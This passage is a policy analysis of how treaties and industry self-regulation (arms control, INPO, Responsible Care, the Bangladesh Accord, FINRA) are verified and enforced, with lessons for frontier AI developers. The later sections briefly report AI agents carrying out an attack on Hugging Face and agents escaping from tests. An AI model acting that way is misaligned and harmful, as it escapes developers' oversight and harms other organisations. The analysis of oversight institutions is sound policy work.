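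They model a state that might secretly build a weapon and another that can watch it and respond. In each period, an attempt to build the weapon costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Let G be what the weapon would be worth to the builder compared with being punished, S the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race, and δ the weight that the builder gives to the next period. If τ is the chance of catching an attempt in one period, there is a deal that the builder won't secretly break as long as:

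**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**

The left side is the most the builder can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With made-up values of S = 20, G = 60, k = 1 and δ = 0.9, the other state has to catch only 16 percent of attempts if each has a 10 percent chance of success per period, but 43 percent if the chance is 20 percent. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore need closer monitoring.

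But the monitoring also must not expose the builder to attack. Suppose any inspection good enough to catch more than 30 percent of attempts would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. The two sides could then agree about the slower weapon but not the faster one. Coe and Vaynman find that without this second problem, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon, by making inspections so thorough that neither side would be worse off than if it had never signed.

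After the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it couldn't prove this without opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

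Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships because inspections weren't necessary. Britain's navy expected to hear of a new battleship from spies or other sources long before anyone could finish it. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain objected that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.

The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can limit the secrets that inspections expose. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into the most secret American factories. The two sides settled for less access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

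Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't show that the danger of inspections caused all of that spending. They rely heavily on what officials wrote at the time, and an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can still object to it by citing the risk of spying. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their generals were mostly hiding their own incompetence, so a change in politics may have mattered as much as the better inspection plan. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, considers why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce an agreement.

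A standing organisation can help with the danger of exposure, because its inspectors could see everything and tell the other side only whether the inspected country had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the inspectors, and Iraq had good reason not to. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks, and Iran suspended cooperation with it. Whether or not the accusation was fair, other countries will remember it when asked to admit inspectors.

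### Do governments keep treaties that ask little of them?

Despite these failures, governments seem to keep most of their treaties, and few treaties have strong penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warn against concluding from this that penalties don't matter. They imagine a school orchestra that cuts three-quarters of its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than its rivals. The orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose what to promise and avoid promises they expect one another to break.

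They argue that the key factor is how far an agreement makes a country depart from what it would have done anyway. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent and punish cheating on agreed cuts by going back to high tariffs for a while. The threat of two periods of punishment can support a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts get deeper.

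Several arms treaties fit this pattern. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about the number each side already had or was building. The second agreement would have allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more of its members, and they often broke it. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced. Coe and Vaynman consider the treaty a success because it held back battleship building for more than a decade. Both descriptions can be right, because spies can count battleships much more easily than they can determine their weight.

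Countries enforced world trade rules more strictly as the rules required more of them. Under the old system, the losing country could block a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. When members agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose panel rulings took effect unless every member objected. The organisation decided whether an injured country was entitled to impose sanctions, but the country still imposed them itself.

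The INF Treaty is an awkward case for Downs and colleagues because it demanded a great deal and had no formal penalties. They reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have disarmed anyway. That argument is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaty.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the opposing case that governments usually mean to keep their treaties, since they put so much work into negotiating them and their officials are used to following rules. When a government falls short, the cause is more often vague wording, lack of money or skill, or the time that changes take than a decision to break the treaty. The paper therefore favours clarifying the rule or helping the government over punishing it. It compares treaties to speed limits, where the roads still work even though police tolerate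 drivers who go ten miles an hour too fast.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled a breach of their 1972 treaty on missile defences without an outside authority. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, but the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres inside its border. American satellites spotted it in 1983. The United States complained for years and linked the matter to future agreements, but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to take the radar down.

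The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, regards such patience as a weakness. It argues that Washington usually hesitates to act on breaches to protect the negotiations, and keeps its own promises long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk case only partly supports the patient approach, because the radar took years to build and didn't threaten the balance of power, so the United States could safely wait six years. A developer might have only six weeks to respond if a rival began a forbidden training run.

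Later events weakened another example in *On Compliance*. The paper cited North Korea, which had recently accepted inspections under pressure, as evidence of how firmly governments dealt with breaches of the NPT.

Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how well governments keep their treaties in general, and they treat the tendency to comply as a useful assumption. Counting kept promises therefore won't settle the argument. Nearly all the serious breaches in this section were deliberate, and explaining the rules more clearly wouldn't have stopped them. But deliberate breaches are also the ones that historians write about, while the INF commission settled many questions about procedure without publicity.

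AI developers would probably have both honest disagreements and deliberate violations. Two companies could honestly disagree about whether two linked training runs count as one, and a meeting of engineers should be able to settle that. Hiding a training run would need a stronger response. The argument about easy promises also applies to the White House Accord. Even if every signatory meets its deadlines, we will learn little about whether any of them would keep a promise to slow down.

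### What made an organisation necessary?

| Agreement | What it limits | Who checks | Who handles disputes | Scale | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 2 sides | Medium-range missiles, to zero | Each other | A joint commission, by agreement | 2,692 missiles destroyed, 1,391 inspections | The US alleged one for years, then left |
| New START, 2 countries | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Each other | A joint commission, by agreement | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Inspections stopped and the US withheld data |
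| Biological Weapons Convention, almost 190 | All biological weapons | Nobody | Members' meetings or the Security Council | No inspections under the treaty | Outsiders lacked proof for about 15 years |
| NPT, about 190 | The spread of nuclear weapons | The IAEA | The IAEA's board, then the Security Council | About 3,000 checks a year | North Korea left and built a bomb |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 193 | All chemical weapons | The OPCW | The OPCW's council and full membership | 72,304 tonnes destroyed | Syria lost its vote |

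A shared inspectorate becomes much more practical as the number of parties grows. Two countries that inspect each other need two inspection arrangements, one in each direction. Five would need 20, and 190 would need 35,910. A shared inspectorate needs only one for each party. It also spares small countries the expense of training their own experts and applies the same standard to everyone.

How much anyone can check depends on how easily the weapons can be counted, whether or not there is an organisation. Two governments could count missiles without one. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention didn't have an organisation, but one would have struggled too, because biological weapons are hard to count. Chemical weapons fall in between. Inspectors could watch a declared stockpile until it was gone, but they have to keep visiting factories because industry can always make more weapons.

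Agreements need a neutral party when their members have different obligations. If Russia builds a missile that a treaty bans for both countries, the United States can build one too. It can't respond in kind when a country that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons breaks that promise, because the United States never made the same promise. Someone else has to decide whether there was a breach and what should follow. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons would probably not want inspectors who worked for the countries that kept them, either. Unequal cuts are less of a problem when both sides accept the same limit. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but neither country was left with any of the banned missiles.

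Five or so cases can't prove any of this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, may have done better than the Biological Weapons Convention partly because governments negotiated it as the Cold War was ending. But in every case, with or without an organisation, only other governments could seriously punish a powerful country. The agencies were most useful for inspecting and for reaching a finding that the accused country couldn't veto.

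### How AI companies differ from countries with missiles

An agreement in which five developers make the same promise would be closer to the INF Treaty than to the NPT. With so few parties and equal obligations, each developer could punish a breach by dropping its own restraint. They would need a shared inspectorate mainly because companies don't want their rivals' engineers inspecting them. If the agreement gave the leading company a higher limit than the rest, the others would have the same reason to want a neutral judge as non-nuclear countries have under the NPT.

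Inspectors can count chips, as they can count missiles. A trained model is more like a germ, because its owner can delete it in front of witnesses, keep a copy on a disk, and use that copy to run as many more as its chips allow. An agreement that requires companies to give up a model is therefore much weaker than one that limits the chips they use to train the next one.

Inspections also carry a different risk for AI companies than for states. The danger is that a rival learns a company's methods and catches up within months, rather than that an enemy learns where to aim an air strike. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory is a good model for developers because it confirmed one fact and revealed almost nothing else. Unlike Iraq, which could do little about the CIA's spying, companies can also sue an evaluator who leaks their secrets.

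The number of parties is less stable among AI companies than among countries. New countries rarely form, and few existing ones could build nuclear weapons quickly, but investors can finance a new AI developer within a year, and that developer will not have signed any existing agreement. However, companies are subject to governments. No one could make Russia readmit American inspectors in 2022, but a legislature can require a company by law to admit inspectors.

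## What made industry safety agreements work or fail?

Companies in several dangerous industries have agreed on safety rules among themselves, usually after a disaster at one company made the public distrust all of them. American nuclear utilities set up a joint inspectorate in 1979. American chemical companies adopted a common code about ten years later, and in 2013 clothing brands signed a contract with trade unions about factories in Bangladesh. The utilities' and brands' agreements seem to have worked much better than the chemical companies' code.

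### Nuclear plants that inspected one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that owned nuclear plants formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, on the advice of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gave the first detailed account of what followed. The utilities were hostages because the public would probably hold all of them responsible for the next accident at any one.

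Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO. Members have to open their plants to INPO's teams, respond to their findings, and lend experienced staff to inspect other utilities' plants. A team usually spends about two weeks at a plant, reading records and watching people work. In 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

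INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but its president has traditionally shown them to the utilities' chief executives at a private yearly meeting, where each can see whose plants are doing badly. A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account. The insurer covers only INPO members, so a utility can't easily leave INPO.

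The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can also close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Pressure from other utilities could still work very slowly. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO later wrote that the inspectors raised concerns about supervision, standards and culture with the utility's chief executive at the end of that visit. In January 1986 INPO's president sent the utility's chairman a written warning, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local campaign group.

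When the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut on 31 March 1987, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, had known for 27 months that the plant was getting worse. The NRC had been slow too, since one of its inspectors had seen an operator dozing at the controls in 1985. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) blamed control room operators for being inattentive and managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

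INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. According to TMIA, the utility's president resigned in February 1988 after an unusually critical INPO report called Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The NRC later fined the utility $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, because 33 reactor workers had slept or been negligent on the job (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). But the shutdown cost the utility about $250 million, mostly for changes to the plant and replacement power (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*), so losing permission to operate was a penalty about 200 times as large as the fine.

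Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, considers INPO a surprising success. Much of the other praise comes from the industry, including the INPO leaders who described its work to a presidential commission in 2010 (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. INPO probably helped, but no one can say by how much, because the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same years and every utility joined INPO, which left no non-members for comparison.

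### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

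Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed the functions members had to perform but not the results they had to achieve. For example, a member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but chose its own target. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its factories or by using less paper in its offices.

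Each member company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, with no outside inspection. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was light partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

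King and Lenox tested the programme using official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Companies with dirtier plants than others in their branch were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly, relative to their branch, than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in yearly improvement, and controlling for fixed differences between companies made it statistically insignificant. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

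Non-members seem to have responded to the programme more than members did. From 1990, non-members' yearly improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. This may be because the programme drew attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join Responsible Care for protection, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that wouldn't directly affect the plant they were studying. For example, pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it wouldn't by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

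Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. On average, belonging to Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to a statistically similar plant outside it. Since pollution at all the plants fell by about 4 percent a year, this is equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The size of the harm is uncertain. An earlier draft of the study, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, found no significant average effect, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase.

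Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The estimates differ so much that the exact size of the effect is doubtful, but both suggest that members had fewer accidents.

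### When the chemical industry added auditors

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The scheme began in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits and had to renew their certificates every three years. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not whether its emissions are below any particular level.

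This change let researchers test what inspection adds. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019, published version) compared members with non-members before and after 2005, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

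The auditors may have arrived too late to make much difference. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 percent in 1988, so plants outside the programme also had to do most of them. Members also hire their own auditors, which gives those auditors the same reason to be lenient that auditors in Gujarat had.

However, two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certification, found that certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. The results for Responsible Care therefore don't show that outside audits are useless.

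### Clothing brands that signed a contract with unions

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, mostly garment workers. Auditors hired under brands' voluntary codes had visited factories in the building, but they mainly looked at working conditions and didn't establish whether the building was safe. Within weeks, a group of clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Almost 200 brands and retailers from more than 20 countries eventually joined, and their suppliers employed 2.5 million workers, according to DW.

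Each brand had to disclose the factories it bought from, help pay for inspections, and make its suppliers carry out the repairs that inspectors ordered. It also had to offer suppliers terms that made the repairs affordable, such as loans or higher prices. Each brand's yearly contribution depended on how much it bought and was capped at $500,000.

Engineers working for the Accord inspected more than 1,600 factories for structural, fire and electrical dangers and published their reports. The factories and brands couldn't choose the engineers or edit the findings. Inspectors could ask for an immediate evacuation if a building seemed likely to collapse.

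The signatories also created a steering committee, with equal numbers of union and company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee appointed the chief inspector and controlled the budget. It heard disputes first and could decide them by majority vote within 21 days. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

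The Accord was a contract, but it had a small governing body from the start. Its committee could rule against a brand that disagreed, and its inspectors decided what each factory had to repair. The signatories had no practical alternative, because a contract couldn't list in advance every crack and locked exit in 1,600 buildings. But the committee had authority only over signatories, and brands could decline to renew when the agreement expired after five years.

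A factory that refused to make repairs lost its orders from every brand in the Accord. The brands cut off more than 100 factories for this. A brand that didn't meet its own obligations could face arbitration. *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2018) reports that the unions brought cases against two brands in 2016. The unions accused one brand of not requiring its suppliers to remove hazards in time.

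The first brand settled in December 2017, on terms that Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* describes as confidential. The second settled the next month and agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, plus $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to IndustriALL. The repair money was about $13,000 a factory at most. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) says both brands had met all the terms by July 2018.

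Both cases took more than a year to settle, and arbitration that slow would do little to deter an AI developer. The tribunal also kept the brands' names secret, so neither suffered much public embarrassment.

Repairs were also slow, and most factories missed their early deadlines. By mid-2018 they had fixed about 85 percent of the dangers found in the first inspections, and the figure later passed 90 percent. These figures come from the Accord itself and include only the dangers inspectors were looking for. In July 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory under the Accord, whose inspections didn't cover boilers at the time.

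A second agreement, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, provides a rough comparison. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies founded it after the same disaster. No unions signed it, so unions couldn't take its members to arbitration. By the end of 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed about nine-tenths of their repairs, roughly the same share as under the Accord. The Alliance covered fewer factories, and they may have been safer to begin with. Even so, the comparison suggests that arbitration mattered less than having a group of buyers who would stop ordering from a dangerous factory, which both agreements had.

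The Accord also needed the host government's permission. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government objected to foreign inspectors, and a court in Dhaka ordered the Accord to leave. In 2020, after a long dispute, it handed its work in Bangladesh to a new council that also includes factory owners.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The table compares the features that might explain the results.

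| | INPO | Responsible Care until 2004 | Responsible Care from 2005 | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, among brands that bought from Bangladesh |
| Who inspects | INPO, with staff from other utilities | Each member assesses itself | Auditors that members hire | Engineers answering to a joint committee |
| What a failing company can lose | Cheap insurance, and permission to operate | Almost nothing | Its certificate | Orders, for a factory, or money, for a brand |
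| Regulator in reserve | Strong | Didn't enforce the codes | Didn't enforce the codes | Weak |
| Result | Probably safer plants | No cut in pollution, but fewer accidents | No detectable further change | Most known dangers repaired |

Shared reputation helps explain why companies made these agreements. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government consider untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe. But shared reputation can't explain why the chemical companies and the nuclear utilities had different results, because the chemical companies shared a reputation as much as the utilities did.

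A joint programme can even weaken the safety incentive that comes from a shared reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* finds that accidents at one chemical company did more harm to others after a major crisis, and that this harm shrank once the industry had set up its joint programme. The smaller harm benefits the other companies but gives them less reason to care whether the next accident happens. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion without changing how they run their plants.

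The chemical association and INPO both relied on embarrassment in front of other chief executives, and the chemical association considered it the best way to put pressure on members, so it doesn't explain the difference either. The chemical executives compared reports that companies had written about themselves, while INPO's executives saw ratings from people who had spent two weeks in the plant. Inspection probably made the embarrassment more effective. The checks in 2005 that companies had management systems made no measurable difference, which suggests that inspection has to cover what actually happens in a plant.

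The difference in penalties fits the pollution results well. The nuclear utilities and garment factories could lose their business, while the chemical companies risked very little. The accident results don't fit, because the chemical industry's Responsible Care program seems to have reduced accidents without penalties or outside inspectors.

A plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, while most of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on other people. A company that learns how to prevent explosions will want to do so whatever its competitors do, but it gains much less from paying to cut its pollution and would gain most if only its competitors paid. Sharing good practice may therefore be enough to prevent accidents, while cutting pollution is closer to a prisoner's dilemma and needs penalties.

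Rees thinks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mattered a great deal to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to King and Lenox, he calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and also notes that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care and that government regulation limited competition among its members. The closure of the Peach Bottom plant supports his view. Its managers had heard INPO's criticism for more than two years, but the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill similarly recommended that oil companies create a body like INPO, but only as a supplement to government oversight.

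The Bangladesh Accord worked without a strong regulator because the brands could take away a factory's income. But the brands were mostly policing other companies. The factory owners had to make the repairs, which the brands helped pay for, and faced the harshest penalty. The Accord is therefore good evidence that buyers can impose safety on their suppliers, but weaker evidence that competitors can impose it on themselves.

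Researchers tend to combine the explanations. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes use pressure from governments or campaign groups to discipline members, have impartial outsiders check compliance, and give members a way to change the rules. INPO and the Accord had versions of all three. There are too few cases to tell whether a programme could work with only two of them.

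### Which of these do AI developers have?

Frontier developers already share a reputation. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but the nonprofits that went to court in November asked for a freeze on advanced AI development at five companies. As in the chemical industry, a shared reputation gives developers a reason to make a joint promise but doesn't ensure they will keep it.

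Anthropic and OpenAI have some inspection, since embedded evaluators can watch how they work, as INPO's teams do at nuclear plants, although the companies chose the evaluators themselves. The audits under the White House Accord could turn out more like Responsible Care's certification, confirming that a company has safety procedures without checking how often its AI agents escape from a test.

Vague promises attract poor performers, who join a programme to hide among better ones. Lenox (2004) calls this adverse selection in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. He also warns of moral hazard, when members adopt the rules on paper but don't follow them, and of free riding, when companies enjoy the benefits without contributing. A careless developer could gain more than a careful one from signing the White House Accord, because customers can't easily tell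 their safety practices apart.

AI developers face almost no penalties for breaking their safety agreements. No agreement so far ties a company's insurance to its evaluators' findings or commits the other members to act against one that fails. Large customers and suppliers could withhold business, as the clothing brands did. A government department could refuse to buy from any developer without independent evaluators, and a cloud company could refuse to rent it chips. Buyers would have less power over a developer than the brands had over a garment factory, because there are few good substitutes for a leading AI model.

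Frontier AI developers also have no regulator like the NRC. The FRONTIER Act would create a power somewhat like the one the NRC used to close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

In INPO's first decades, most utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility could let another's engineers study its control room without losing customers. AI developers can't inspect one another in the same way because they compete for the same customers.

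AI developers can most easily copy the parts of industry safety agreements that help with accidents. Each developer already has selfish reasons to keep its agents from escaping, so it would want to use a fix that a rival discovers. Slowing down AI development is more like cutting pollution, because the developer that does it bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

Developers could also adopt private ratings like INPO's without waiting for a new law. If the chief executives of the four companies in METR's pilot assessment agreed that each would see comparable safety ratings for all four companies, each would know which rival was least careful, and none would have to reveal how capable its models are. The ratings would put pressure on a company that cared what the others thought of it, but Peach Bottom's managers kept the plant running as before through more than two years of that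 kind of pressure from INPO.

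## Can a standards body set up by the companies govern them?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent organisation to set safety standards for the most capable AI models. Tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA gets most of its power from federal law, but the Standards Authority would start without such a law. Safety standards usually don't work well without legal backing, though some other kinds of standards do.

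### Standards that enforce themselves

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the internet's traffic, sets out how two computers number the pieces of a message, confirm that each piece arrived and resend any that got lost. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the largely volunteer body that publishes it, has no inspectors and can't fine anyone. Engineers check their software by connecting it to other people's. Software that doesn't follow the rules can't exchange data properly, so nobody will use it.

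TCP is a compatibility standard, which lets different products work together. Frontier developers already follow such standards. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Although a rival had written it, OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about six months because it made their own products more useful.

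A company usually does best by following a compatibility standard when its rivals follow it too. But a safety standard costs money to follow, and a company that ignores it may lose nothing. A developer that skips a month of safety tests can reach customers a month sooner with a model that works just as well with everyone else's software. A safety standard can therefore put companies in a prisoner's dilemma, so it needs someone to test for cheating and consequences for companies that cheat.

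TCP also contains a rule that is more like a safety standard. In October 1986 the internet became so congested that one connection in California slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Engineers responded with a rule that computers send data more slowly when the network is congested. A computer that ignores it can still connect to all the others, and it gets more than its share of the network. Most people obey the rule only because it comes with their operating system and they never think of changing it. AI developers write their own training software, so a rule about slowing down couldn't rely on them to leave a default setting unchanged.

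The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells two kinds of AI safety assessment that show how much the penalty matters. One is for high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI examines the developer's technical documents and quality management and, where relevant, the model's abilities and data. European law requires an outside assessment before some high-risk systems can be sold, and the requirements for these biometric systems apply from December 2027. BSI is still seeking official approval to issue the certificates the law requires.

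The other assessment is voluntary. BSI checks how well a company manages the risks of one AI product, using an American government framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes gets a certificate and BSI's Mark of Trust. BSI may be equally thorough in both assessments, but only the legally required one can keep a product off the market.

### How FINRA makes brokers obey

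FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches each day's trading for manipulation, licenses the people who sell securities and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit that lives on its members' fees. Its power over them works in four steps:

1. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join.
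2. FINRA's examiners visit members and can demand records and sworn testimony. FINRA can bar anyone who refuses from the industry.
3. If a panel finds that a member broke the rules, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it.
4. The member can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and then to a federal court. The SEC also has to approve most of FINRA's new rules and can change existing ones.

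In 2021 FINRA ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and other failures. This was then FINRA's largest penalty, and about 7 percent of Robinhood's 2020 revenue. A firm like Robinhood has a strong reason to pay, because expulsion from FINRA would end its business with the public.

FINRA finds it hard to collect a fine when it can't threaten expulsion. Its predecessor expelled a small firm called Fiero Brothers and fined it $1 million. The firm had already lost its membership and didn't pay. FINRA sued, but in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA had no authority to collect its fines through the courts.

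The SEC's supervision also protects members from FINRA. In 2024 another federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

### What is left without the law?

The table shows what would happen to FINRA's powers if a voluntary body tried to copy them.

| Power | What federal law adds | What a voluntary body could do |
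|---|---|---|
| Membership | A firm can't serve the public without joining | Offer benefits that make companies want to join |
| Examinations | Refusing can end a broker's career | Require access by contract, for as long as a company stays |
| Fines | A firm that doesn't pay can lose its business | Take the fine from a deposit that the company made when it joined |
| Expulsion | The firm has to stop serving the public | Take away a badge, while the company keeps its models and chips |
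| Outside review | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Appoint an independent arbitrator |

A voluntary body can use most of the same procedures as FINRA, but a member will accept a penalty only if leaving would be worse. Suppose membership is worth $1 billion to a developer because cautious customers prefer members. The developer would probably pay a $50 million fine to stay. If the body told it to delay a model for three months, at a cost of $2 billion, it would do better to resign. A stockbroker would lose its whole business by leaving FINRA, so FINRA can demand far more.

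A contract could make leaving slower. If members had to give a year's notice and admit inspectors until the year was over, a company couldn't hide a breach by resigning just before an inspection. It could still resign openly, much as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and start racing a year later.

American securities dealers have tried self-regulation with and without legal backing. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the law that supported their industry code. Leading firms then set up the Investment Bankers Conference, which other dealers were free to ignore. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of dealers to discipline their members under the SEC's supervision, and the conference became FINRA's predecessor the following year. The new law also let members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so staying out became expensive. Some dealers stayed out anyway,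 and Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

AI developers could copy the discounts by giving some benefit only to members. Cheaper insurance or a preference in government purchasing would be better than early warning of security flaws, though the companies would need insurers or governments to offer them. Early warning is the more obvious benefit, but withholding it from outsiders would make everyone less safe, and excluding competitors also carries antitrust risk.

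### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body in an essay on 14 July 2026. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power.

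Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman were among those who endorsed Hassabis's plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts that plan with Amodei's stronger proposal for a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day.

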